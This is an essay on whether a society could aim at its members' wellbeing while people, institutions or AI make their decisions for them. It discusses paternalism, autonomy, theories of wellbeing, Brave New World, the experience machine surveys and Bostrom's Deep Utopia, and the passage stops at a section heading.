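# Wellbeing as a society's governing goal when people no longer make their own decisions

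## What wellbeing, autonomy, paternalism and delegation mean

In philosophy, wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Health is at most one part of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, though ordinary speech links the word to health. Almost every moral theory gives wellbeing some weight, and governments, doctors and relatives often act for the sake of someone else's. Sometimes they do this by taking a decision away from the person it concerns. Governments, for example, require people to pay into pensions and motorcyclists to wear helmets, and they order blood transfusions for minors whose religion forbids them.

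Measures like these cover one decision at a time. The larger question is whether a society could defensibly aim at its members' wellbeing while other people, institutions or machines made their decisions for them. The argument that it could is short:

1. A society should promote the wellbeing of its members.
2. Others could promote that wellbeing better than people's own decisions do.
3. So others should make the decisions.

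Somebody might reject the first line because they think a state exists to keep the peace and protect rights, and that how well its citizens' lives go is their own affair. A more radical objection is to the idea of wellbeing itself. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" means nothing beyond "good", and T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that ethics doesn't need a general notion of wellbeing, since our duties are to help people in particular ways, such as by relieving their pain. One answer to Scanlon in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people plainly do weigh one part of their good against another, for instance when a well-paid job would take them far from their friends. Anyone deciding for them would have to weigh these things too.

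The claim that others would decide better may be factually wrong. Gerald Dworkin, the American philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, considers the possibility that state interference nearly always does more harm than good but occasionally helps. He argues that if nobody can identify the helpful cases, anyone who judges rules by their results should reject any rule permitting interference, and should not try to decide case by case either. And if making one's own decisions is part of a good life, an overseer who takes them over, however competent, removes some of the wellbeing he means to increase.

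A person could also accept both premises but reject the conclusion, agreeing that a stranger would run her life better but holding that she has the right to run it herself. Followers of Immanuel Kant take this view, arguing that overruling a rational adult for her own benefit treats her merely as a means, even though the end is her own good.

John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic attack on this kind of interference, seems to have raised both sorts of objection. In *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin found two arguments in Mill, one from consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. The argument from consequences creates only a presumption against interfering, which someone who really did know better could rebut. The argument from free choice is harder to rebut that way, although Dworkin thought even it allowed some paternalism.

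### Three theories of wellbeing

The standard division of theories of wellbeing comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, wellbeing consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to desire theory, it consists of getting what one wants, or would want if informed. According to objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes Parfit's scheme and offers a more expansive one, but Parfit's identifies the differences that matter most to the question of who should decide.

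The orphan monk is a standard case against the simpler desire theories. A young man has trained for the monastery since early childhood. He may now stay, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay, with no idea what the other lives are like. Suppose we add to the original case that gardening would please him most, and that cooking would please him less but bring him friends and teach him a good deal. A hedonist overseer would then send him to the garden, an objective-list overseer would send him to the kitchen, and an overseer who followed his present wishes would leave him in the monastery. Each would be promoting his wellbeing as they understood it. So the claim that others could promote his wellbeing better has no definite meaning until someone chooses a theory of wellbeing, and whoever chooses it has already made a large decision for him.

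Desire theorists can reply that the monk's wish counts for little because it rests on ignorance, and that the desires that matter are those he would have if he knew the facts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the monk would want the kitchen once informed but does not want it now, putting him there satisfies no desire he has. Any benefit must then come from something else, such as an objective list. An overseer who relies on informed desire therefore cannot just work out what the monk would want and impose it. He has to tell the monk about kitchens and see whether he comes to want one.

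Informed desires can be odd, too. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she is informed and has no neurosis, an informed-desire theorist must accept that counting grass is the best life for her. People who cannot accept this tend to adopt a list theory, and are then accused of elitism for telling others what is good for them regardless of what they like or want. Some list theorists soften the view so that an item on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Others could accept the charge and reply that an elitist theory could still be true.

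Another of Parfit's cases against desire theory should worry any government that aims at satisfied citizens. He imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Anyone who then goes without it suffers severely. If wellbeing depended only on how much desire a life satisfies, starting on the drug would be an improvement, because each day would add another strong desire and its fulfilment. A state could then raise wellbeing by creating desires that it could satisfy. The usual fix is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, including the desire not to be an addict. Hedonists avoid the problem because the drug gives no pleasure, but they have to answer Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience one likes.

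These theories leave open how much wellbeing matters compared with other things. Welfarism is the view that only wellbeing matters in itself, and that freedom, equality and knowledge matter only to the extent that they make lives go better. The view is appealing because it is hard to see why anyone should value something that is good for nobody. But it is hard to reconcile with the belief that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when the punishment benefits no one.

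The first premise of the argument does not commit anyone to welfarism, because a society can promote wellbeing and value other things as well. Welfarism matters at the last step, where a welfarist who accepts both premises has few grounds for rejecting the conclusion. The complaint "but it was her decision" seems to appeal to something other than how well her life goes. Defenders of rights have tried to make that complaint compatible with welfarism by treating freedom as one of the goods to which people have a right, though it is disputed which views count as welfarist. People who reject welfarism can object more easily. They can hold a very elitist view of the good life and still maintain that no one may force it on others, which is close to Mill's position on some readings.

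### Autonomy and self-government

Personal autonomy means directing one's life by one's own judgement and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most accounts require that a person be competent, meaning able to reason and to control herself, and that the desires she acts on be in some sense her own. Freedom is, roughly, the ability to do what one wants, whereas autonomy concerns where those wants come from. A society that let its members do whatever they wanted but shaped all their desires would leave them free but not autonomous.

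The same entry distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Basic autonomy is enough to bar others from taking over a person's decisions. Evidence that people are impulsive or badly informed shows that they fall short of the ideal, but showing that they lack basic autonomy would take much more.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* recounts that in ancient Greece the word described self-governing city-states and rarely people. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later connected mastery over oneself with taking part in legislation, and Kant, according to the same encyclopedia, applied the idea of self-government to the individual will. Personal autonomy and self-government, which is a people's making of its own collective decisions, can exist without each other, though this shared history makes them easy to confuse. A benevolent monarch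 might let every subject choose a trade, a spouse and a religion, which would leave personal autonomy largely intact in a country with no self-government. A woman in a democracy may vote in every election and live with a husband who makes all her other decisions. An argument for handing over private decisions is therefore not enough to support handing over government, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

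### Paternalism

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or substituting for it, without consent and for that person's own good. Dworkin's analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the usual starting point. One party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something when three conditions hold:

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
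- X does it without Y's consent;
- X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds the interference condition the trickiest. Suppose a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but the pills are hers, so it is not obvious that she limits his liberty. The word "only" is also a problem, since legislators often have several reasons for a law. Ryan (2016), in *Paternalism*, rejects part of the analysis and argues that some paternalist acts do not interfere with autonomy. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, widens the condition to cover interference with a person's decision-making as well as her liberty. The wider version suits the present question better, because an institution can leave every option open and still make most of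 the decisions.

Soft paternalism intervenes only where a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. Hard paternalism also overrides informed, voluntary choices. The standard illustration is Mill's man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him (in Dworkin's retelling he speaks only Japanese), a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to die, the soft paternalist must let him go. A hard paternalist may still stop him. Thaddeus Mason Pope, in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), treats soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial and hard paternalism as very controversial, and complains that writers use one word for both.

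Soft paternalism would permit someone to stop the monk at the monastery gate and show him the grange, but not to take the mathematician off the lawn. Once the monk has seen the kitchen and the garden, the decision goes back to him, so soft paternalism gives only limited support for letting others decide. A society that went on deciding for informed adults would need either hard paternalism or their consent. But if life became so complicated that hardly anybody made an informed choice about anything, a soft paternalist would have grounds to step in nearly everywhere.

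A separate question is whether one may correct people's ends or only their means. Making a driver wear a seat belt when he already values safety above convenience corrects his means. Making a rider wear a helmet when he values the feel of the wind in his hair above safety overrules his ends, and Dworkin calls the willingness to do that strong paternalism.

### How decisions leave people's hands

Paternalism is one way people come to live by decisions they did not make. Another common way is delegation, in which a person lets someone else decide on their behalf. Delegation is revocable if the person can take the decision back. For example, an investor delegates revocably when she authorises a fund manager to trade and can withdraw that authority at any time. The manager is not acting paternalistically, because the investor agreed. But a formal right to withdraw may be of little use unless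 she can tell when things are going badly and has somewhere else to take her money.

Irrevocable delegation begins with the same consent, but the person cannot later withdraw it. Mill's example was a contract to sell oneself into slavery, which he thought the law should not allow. Dworkin reads this ban as restricting a person's autonomy now to preserve it later. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who freely submits to another's command remains autonomous. She does if autonomy depends only on how she reached the decision, but some philosophers also require independence in the life she goes on to lead. This stricter view risks making "autonomous" a label for ways of life the theorist happens to approve of, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On either view, once she wants to leave, others can hold her to the agreement only by overriding her present will.

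People can also drift into giving up their decisions without planning to. A person takes advice on one matter, then on ten, and after some years no longer knows how to manage without it. Kant remarked on how convenient it is to remain a minor, and Alexis de Tocqueville feared that citizens of democracies would trade autonomy for comfort under an attentive bureaucracy. The Cosmos Institute's *Reflections from Aspen Institute's Socrates Seminar* cites both warnings and adds that algorithms might also decide for us. Theodore Scaltsas, an emeritus professor of ancient philosophy at Edinburgh, expects regulation to speed up the process. In *Post-AI Democracy*, Scaltsas (2023) argued that people will trust AI because the state regulates it, and so will gradually surrender their autonomy to its decisions about everything. This forecast could easily be wrong, since regulators might also insist that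 people keep the final say. Theories of paternalism have difficulty with such drift, because there may be no single act of interference to object to and nobody who set out to interfere.

Imposition means that others make a decision for someone without asking, or after that person has refused. Compulsory pension contributions are an imposition on anyone who would rather spend the money. Some philosophers defend such measures by arguing that we would all agree to them if we had suitable knowledge and motivation, much as we might agree in advance to be briefly restrained if depression ever made us suicidal. This hypothetical agreement may justify a measure, but it does not make the measure delegation, which requires people to have actually agreed.

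### Choice as a means and choice as a part

Choice has instrumental value if it leads to wellbeing, and constitutive value if it is part of wellbeing. On a country walk, for example, walking is both the way to reach the far end of the valley and the activity itself. Someone who drives the same route gets there sooner but misses the walk.

If choice is only a means, it loses value when someone or something else can choose better. Hedonists have to accept this. They can count the pleasure some people take in deciding, but on their view a choice that neither gives pleasure nor leads to any has no value. For desire theorists, the value of choosing depends on the person, because people who want to run their own affairs lose something when others run them, while those who would rather not may lose nothing. Objective-list theorists can include autonomy on their list of things that are good for people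 in their own right.

The idea that choice is part of living well goes back to Aristotle. He held that the good of any being lies in performing its characteristic activity well. For humans that activity is reasoning, so a good human life consists in reasoning well, in accordance with the virtues. Such a life includes choice (*proairesis*). If someone else does the reasoning, a person may end up with the right work, diet and friends but still not have done what living well consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known objection that the argument appears to move, without justification, from what makes someone a good example of humanity to what is good for that person. A sceptic can reply that her own good lies in pleasure, power or honour.

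In *Reconceiving 'Wellbeing' in AI Governance* (2023), Scaltsas applies the Aristotelian view to government by machines. He writes that a well-designed AI that managed society would decide what is good for each person and give everyone access to health services, education, work and housing. He calls this social prosperity rather than wellbeing, because our conception of wellbeing includes the agent's own choice. He leaves open whether anything could justify giving up wellbeing for social prosperity, and whether people will get to vote on it.

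The argument depends on what "built into" means. If choice is a necessary condition of wellbeing, people without it lack wellbeing however good their medicine and housing are, and Scaltsas's conclusion may be true only by definition. A woman with an untreated illness and full control of her affairs might still reasonably envy people who are prosperous but have no choice. If choice is one ingredient among several, it matters how much it counts relative to the others.

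An invented example makes the competition explicit. Give each of two lives a score for everything good in it apart from autonomy, and a second score, from 0 to 1, for autonomy. A self-directed life gets 60 and 1. A managed life gets 80 and 0.2. Let *w* be the number of points that full autonomy is worth. The self-directed life is better only if

60 + *w* > 80 + 0.2*w*

which means that 0.8*w* must exceed 20, and *w* must exceed 25. With *w* at 10 the managed life wins by 82 to 70. With *w* at 40 the self-directed life wins by 100 to 88.

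Nobody has measured *w*, and probably nobody could. Still, the sum shows that a good enough manager can make the managed life score higher even when autonomy is on the list of goods. If better management raised the 80 to 100, *w* would have to exceed 50 for the unmanaged life to score higher. The threshold is also 50 if the 80 stays the same but the manager leaves people 0.6 of their autonomy instead of 0.2. A hedonist sets *w* at zero, because the other goods already include any pleasure people take in choosing. No value of *w*, however large, can represent Scaltsas's view that a life without choice does not qualify as wellbeing, whatever its other score. A Kantian can accept that the managed life scores higher and still deny that this gives anyone the right to impose it.

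## A society engineered for pleasure: Brave New World and the experience machine

Hedonists give choice no value beyond the pleasure it brings. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), set some six centuries in the future, describes a society whose rulers take much the same view. The World State grows its citizens in bottles and assigns each to one of five castes before birth. Alphas do the intellectual work and Epsilons the most menial. Technicians starve Epsilon embryos of oxygen to stunt their brains. Nurses give Delta babies electric shocks as they reach for books and flowers, so that they will avoid both for life. Recorded voices tell sleeping children how lucky they are to be in their caste. The director of the hatchery tells visiting students that the aim is to make people like the work they cannot escape. Adults also have games, casual sex and soma, a drug that cheers them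 up without a hangover.

Near the end of the novel, Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world, defends this system to John the Savage, who grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. Mond argues that people used to turn to God for consolation as they aged, but that citizens who stay young and prosperous until they die have no losses to be consoled for. He says they also have little need for courage or self-control. Conditioning has removed most temptations, and two or three tablets of soma produce the patience that once took years of moral training. The State supplies the benefits of danger through a compulsory monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin.

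Huxley's Savage answers that he likes the inconveniences. He wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him he is claiming the right to be unhappy, and adds the rights to grow old and impotent, to have syphilis and cancer, to go hungry and to catch typhoid. After a long silence the Savage claims them all, and Mond shrugs and says he is welcome to them.

The Savage could mean that a life with danger and poetry goes better despite the pain, or that it goes worse but he is entitled to live it. By accepting Mond's phrase, "the right to be unhappy", he seems to give up the first claim, which is more damaging to the World State. Mond's list is also unfair, since people can read *Othello* without catching typhoid. In a later foreword, Huxley said the story's most serious defect was that the Savage could choose only between an insane life in utopia and a primitive one in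 an Indian village, which Huxley thought hardly less abnormal.

Mond also offers evidence that ordinary people decide badly. In chapter 16 of *Brave New World* he describes how the Controllers once cleared Cyprus and left 22,000 Alphas to run it themselves. Within six years the Alphas were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died the survivors asked the Controllers to take the island back. But the experiment is weak evidence even within the novel, because the Controllers had conditioned every settler to expect high-grade work and had given none of them any practice in government. At most it shows that people govern themselves badly when the State has made them unfit to do so.

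When the Savage complains that the citizens' pleasures have degraded them, Mond asks what position they have fallen from. By the World State's standards a happy, hard-working consumer is perfect, and Mond insists on sticking to one set of postulates. He is right that the verdict depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist has to say that most citizens are doing very well, and can complain only about the pleasures they go without, such as those an undamaged Epsilon might have had. An objective-list theorist can say that they lack knowledge, art and love, however cheerful they are. A simple desire theory supports Mond nearly as much as hedonism does.

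### The experience machine

Readers who recoil from the World State may be reacting to the brain damage or the castes rather than to its pursuit of pleasure. Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, presents a simpler case. Neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes on your head. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While you are inside, you believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

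Nozick expected people to refuse, and he gave three reasons:

- We want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- We want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, and Nozick called plugging in a kind of suicide.
- The machine limits us to a reality that people have made, and many of us want contact with something deeper.

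Nozick then imagined two better machines. A transformation machine would make you whatever sort of person you wanted to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He thought that even these left something out, and he was most disturbed that they would live our lives for us. The result machine resembles a society in which others make the decisions, because the right things happen to people who did not bring them about. In a second version, from 1989, Nozick added that someone on the experience machine would apparently make no choices, and that we want our own choosing, among other things, to be real.

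As an argument against hedonism, the thought experiment has three steps, which Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, reconstructs roughly as follows:

1. We care about things besides how our lives feel from the inside.
2. So how a life feels from the inside is not all that matters about it.
3. So happiness is not the only thing that makes a life go well for the person living it.

The conclusion does not strictly follow, because people can care about things that do them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore recommends reading the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, the best explanation for why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that contact with reality is good for them. The argument is only as strong as this explanation of why people refuse the machine, and since about 2010 philosophers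 have been running surveys to find a better one.

### Why people refuse

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey of 79 first-year students in New Zealand, 84% of whom preferred reality to the machine in Nozick's original scenario. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine had ignored some of the scenario's stipulations, for instance by worrying that it might break down.

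Others may have refused out of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who consider Nozick's offer assume that they now live in reality, so plugging in means giving up the only life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation in 2010 by reversing the offer. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in an experience machine, and to say whether they would unplug. He told some students nothing about their real lives, some that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of those told nothing wanted to return to reality, compared with 13% of the prisoners and 50% of the millionaires.

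The prison result shows little, because there are good reasons to avoid prison. The Monaco result is harder for Nozick's supporters to explain, since half of these students chose to keep an unreal life over a luxurious real one. However, each group had only 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018). Reversing the offer also doesn't remove the bias towards the status quo, which now favours the machine. If that bias explained everything, about as many people should stay in the machine as refuse to enter it. But 84% refused to enter, and only 46% of De Brigard's students stayed when they knew nothing about the alternative. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some preference for reality remains.

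Weijers tried to write a scenario that favoured neither the machine nor reality. In it, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in each without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He must now settle in one or the other, and will not remember choosing. When asked what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on anyone else, about 55% of respondents chose the machine.

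Status quo bias accounts for only part of the change from 16% to 55%. In an earlier round of the experiment, in 2011, Weijers found that 60% of students would connect Boris to the machine if he had already divided his life in this way, compared with 48% if he had not. The rest seems to have come from asking about a stranger and from removing other distractions.

Another comparison in the 2011 round bears directly on the value of choice. The text originally said that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and Weijers later changed it to say that they only felt as if they did. When the text described real autonomy, 60% of students chose the machine, compared with 55% when it described only the feeling of autonomy. With 124 students in one group and 77 in the other, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Weijers was not testing the value of autonomy, and some students may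 have missed the wording, but there is no sign here that many of them cared whether Boris's decisions were really his own.

Another possibility is that people refuse because they do not want to leave their friends and family. When Weijers surveyed 140 Americans online, 42% thought they should accept a place in a machine that would supply enhanced versions of the people they loved. In a second group of 101, who were asked to imagine that their friends and family had all gone into machines of their own, 68% thought so. This might show that people value real relationships more than reality in general, which would still count against hedonism. But a hedonist can reply that life outside the machine would be lonelier and less pleasant without one's family.

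Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that the question about Boris could not test hedonism, because the machine offered him a much more enjoyable life. Someone may think that contact with reality is good for Boris but that enough pleasure would outweigh it. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 respondents, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the remaining eight had ticked the wrong box or believed, despite the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

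Rowland did not let respondents answer that the choice made no difference, which is the answer a convinced hedonist would have wanted to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this mistake serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality meant no loss for Boris. Anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should then choose reality just in case, so the 90% who chose it may include many people who think it matters very little.

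Together, the surveys suggest that most people value contact with reality, but that a large gain in pleasure can outweigh it.

In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and the proportion of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. This may be partly because people are used to pills, but according to the encyclopedia, the pill also changes the question, because it alters how people feel but not what they perceive. Someone who takes it still lives among real people and knows what is going on around her.

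Everyday life in the World State is more like taking the pill than entering the machine. Its citizens have real jobs and real colleagues, and the State has adjusted how they feel about both. Soma resembles the machine only in large doses, as when the Savage's mother spends her last weeks on a continuous drugged holiday. Nozick's case against entering the machine therefore does not apply directly to the World State, but his complaint about machines that live our lives for us does, because the Controllers have decided in advance what each citizen will do and want.

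### The hedonist's defence

Silverstein argues that hedonism would survive even if everyone refused the machine and no bias affected their choice. He imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes nearly everyone crave smoking for its own sake, above everything else. Smoking gives them no pleasure and makes them neglect the rest of their lives, yet they refuse a cure. It is hard to believe that smoking is good for them. If it is not, then a nearly universal desire for something in itself does not prove that having it makes a life go better, and this applies to the desire for reality too.

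Nozick had partly anticipated this. In 1989 he wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. This avoids the cigarette objection, because he no longer infers value from desire. But he also can no longer use the surveys as support, and a hedonist can deny the claim.

Silverstein adds that our dislike of the machine may not be about wellbeing at all. A life in a tank might be ugly, or unworthy of a human being, and still go very well for the person in it. The philosopher James Griffin disagreed, saying he preferred reality because it would make a better life for him to live. Silverstein doubts that anyone's intuitions can separate these kinds of value so neatly. He may be right, but his defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to build a World State. If a life can be full of wellbeing and still lack something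 valuable, a society that aims only at wellbeing may be aiming at too little.

The last part of Silverstein's defence is that people learn to want knowledge or achievement because pursuing them has brought happiness, and eventually want them for their own sake. Our attachment to reality could then be a habit we formed because it brought us pleasure, and it persists when we imagine the experience machine, where it no longer does. Mond makes a similar argument about religion when he tells the Savage that people believe in God because someone has conditioned them to. But the history of a desire does not show that its object is worthless. People may have learned to value friendship because they enjoyed company and still be right that a real friend is better than a simulated one.

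Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, is more willing to admit hedonism's unappealing implications. He describes a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and chooses her own course, enjoying all of it, and a second woman who spends her life from birth in a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences. A hedonist must say that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp concedes that most of us will recoil at this. He replies with a third woman, who has all the achievements and autonomy of the first but enjoys nothing, and he doubts that her life is of any value to her. That doubt is reasonable, but it supports only the view that a good life needs enjoyment, which leaves open that the first woman could still be better off than the second.

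Crisp's other example fits the World State almost exactly. An angel offers an unborn soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster. The oyster's life consists of mild pleasure, like floating drunk in a warm bath, and can last as long as the soul likes. A hedonist can say that the oyster's pleasures never add up to Haydn's, however long they last. But suppose the angel also makes the soul want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's. Crisp thinks that to enjoy an experience is to want it for how it feels, so stronger desire means more enjoyment. He accepts that a hedonist must then call the oyster's life the better one.

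Epsilons are in a similar position to the oyster. A planner who can change what people enjoy doesn't need to find out which lives suit them, because he can decide which lives the State needs and design people to enjoy them. A hedonist can object if another arrangement would have produced more pleasure, but has no objection to the method itself.

### Getting what one has been made to want

Mond tells the Savage that people in the World State "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get." If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, as desire theory holds, they are doing extremely well. Many philosophers have thought that the experience machine is no objection to desire theory, since most people want to live in reality and plugging in would frustrate that desire. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) questions this view. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,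 a minority do want to plug in, and a simple desire theorist must say that the machine is better for them. A state that controlled upbringing could make everyone want to plug in.

The World State is a harder case for desire theorists than Parfit's addictive drug, because its citizens enjoy themselves. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole does not quite solve the problem. The State teaches children in their sleep to be glad of their caste, so they grow up wanting the kind of life it has planned for them.

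Philosophers call desires of this kind adaptive preferences, meaning desires that people form by adjusting to limited options or to conditioning. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox changes his mind without choosing to or noticing. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, and from manipulation, where somebody else shapes the desire. Strictly, then, Epsilons differ from the fox because somebody else shaped their desires and they have never wanted anything different. The fox once wanted the grapes and might want them again if he could reach them.

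The economist Amartya Sen used such preferences to criticise judging how well people live by their pleasure or satisfied desires. A landless labourer or a wife under her husband's control may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small mercies. If an official asks whether they are satisfied, they may well say yes, and their deprivation will not show up in the results. Martha Nussbaum argued similarly in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that women can come to accept poor food or violence as normal. She concluded that governments should secure basic capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do and be certain things, for everyone without waiting for people to want them.

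Adapting to limited options is not always a misfortune. If a pianist loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching, it would be odd to tell her that she is not really happy. Letting people dismiss a preference as adaptive is also politically dangerous, because it gives them an excuse to overrule it. Mond could say that the Savage wants to suffer only because of how he grew up. He would have some grounds for this, since Huxley's foreword describes the reservation's religion as half fertility cult and half ferocious penance. A desire theorist therefore needs a test that discounts the Epsilon's contentment without discounting every desire shaped by upbringing or circumstances.

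### Two repairs

Griffin revised the desire theory to count only informed desires, those people would have if they appreciated the true nature of what they wanted. He criticized theories that count actual desires. In *Well-Being* (1986), in a passage Silverstein quotes, he wrote that "notoriously, we mistake our own interests," and that satisfying even our strongest desires often leaves us no better off.

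Informed desire has different implications for each caste. An Alpha who read the books in Mond's safe might well come to want solitude, science or a family. The World State sends people who develop such wants away to islands. Mond has read the books too, and he gave up a promising career in physics to become a Controller, so information does not lead everyone to leave the system. The technicians have left an Epsilon unable to appreciate *Othello*, and he would probably still prefer his lift and his soma if someone explained the play to him. It is unclear why the desires he would have had with an undamaged brain should settle what is good for him, since he would have been such a different person.

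The more basic difficulty is that a person can be informed without being autonomous. A woman could know all about the alternatives to her life, and know that a recording had taught her to love it, and still love it. Griffin did include autonomy among the things that make a life good, because informed people want to choose their own course, but this makes its inclusion depend on what they want. If conditioning produced people who fully understood self-direction and had no interest in it, an informed-desire theorist would have no reason to say that they were missing anything.

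L. W. Sumner addressed this problem in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) by identifying wellbeing with authentic happiness. A person is happy, in his sense, if she finds her life satisfying by her own standards. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed, meaning she is not mistaken about the conditions of her life, and autonomous, meaning her standards are her own and not the product of indoctrination or manipulation. Occupants of the experience machine fail the first requirement because they are mistaken about nearly everything. The World State's citizens are mistaken about less, but they fail the second because the State has given them the standards by which they judge their lives good.

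Taken strictly, this view is rather harsh, because it implies that a cheerful Epsilon has little or no wellbeing, and perhaps that turning his cheerfulness into misery would make no difference to him. More plausibly, pleasure counts for something wherever it comes from, and a conditioned person's satisfaction is poor evidence that his life is going well. Sumner also needs to distinguish conditioning from ordinary upbringing, because nobody invents her standards from nothing. One possible test is whether a person's upbringing left her able to question what it taught her. The World State fails this test because it makes people hate solitude, keeps them from having any, and locks up the books that might give them doubts.

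Sumner's theory brings autonomy back into wellbeing, but only by requiring that a person's standards be her own. She doesn't have to make the decisions in her life. A woman might grow up among books and people who disagreed with her, think the matter over for years, and then ask a Controller to choose her work, her home and her friends. If she understood the arrangement and was satisfied with it by her own standards, her happiness could be authentic. She would have to remain able to change her mind, because her satisfaction next year must be autonomous too. A Controller who wanted to keep her content would have a motive to weaken that ability.

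## A society where machines do everything better: what remains on a list of goods

Objective-list theorists can easily criticise the World State, because its rulers damage embryos and lock up books. A kinder and more capable society is harder to criticise. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines such a society, in which people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well. No practical purpose requires human effort any more, a condition he calls "post-instrumental", and people can reshape human nature as they please.

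In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do almost all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a culture of leisure that taught them to enjoy sport, nature, the arts and conversation. Under deep redundancy, machines also make the effort people put into leisure unnecessary. Microscopic robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, and AI could edit new skills into their brains without any study.

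The same could happen to judgement. If a machine knew a woman's character and prospects better than she did, she would gain nothing practical by working out for herself which career or city would suit her. She might still make the decisions, since machines can be better than people at everything and still follow instructions. But suppose she and her neighbours let a guardian machine make these decisions too, and it chooses better than they would. Their own choices then have no instrumental value, and anything else they have lost should appear on a list of the things that are good for people.

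### Bostrom's defences

Nick Bostrom compares the things people have to do, such as earning the rent or brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), he considered what might make life good without such necessities. He began with pleasure, which machines could supply in enormous quantities and which he thought might be the most important good. He then added "experience texture", meaning that people could take pleasure in beauty, truth or goodness instead of lying in a blank haze.

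People could also do things for their own sake. Bostrom proposes artificial purposes for activities that need a goal. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but carrying it there by hand would not count. People in such a society could likewise set themselves goals that ruled out machine help.

Some people will want a purpose they did not invent, and Bostrom answers that others can give them one. If Ann cares what Ben wants, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself, no machine can do it for her. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech, which might disappoint the couple if an AI wrote it, however good it was. Some traditions also continue only if people practice them in person. Bostrom suspects that we have many reasons like these but that urgent needs keep us from noticing them.

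*Book Review*, an essay about *Deep Utopia* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats these defences as answers to increasingly strict rules against cheating, and finds the later ones rather gimmicky. It would be silly for one person to promise to be miserable unless another climbs Everest, just to give the climber someone to save. But a child who wants her father at the school play, rather than a more attentive robot, hasn't contrived that wish to give him a purpose, and he has a good reason to go. A more serious doubt is whether there are enough such reasons to fill a life.

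Bostrom also considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a fully meaningful life must produce something of value, which deeply redundant people cannot do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh such goods against each other, so we cannot tell whether the pleasures of utopia would make up for a lack of meaning.

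### Three lists and a theory

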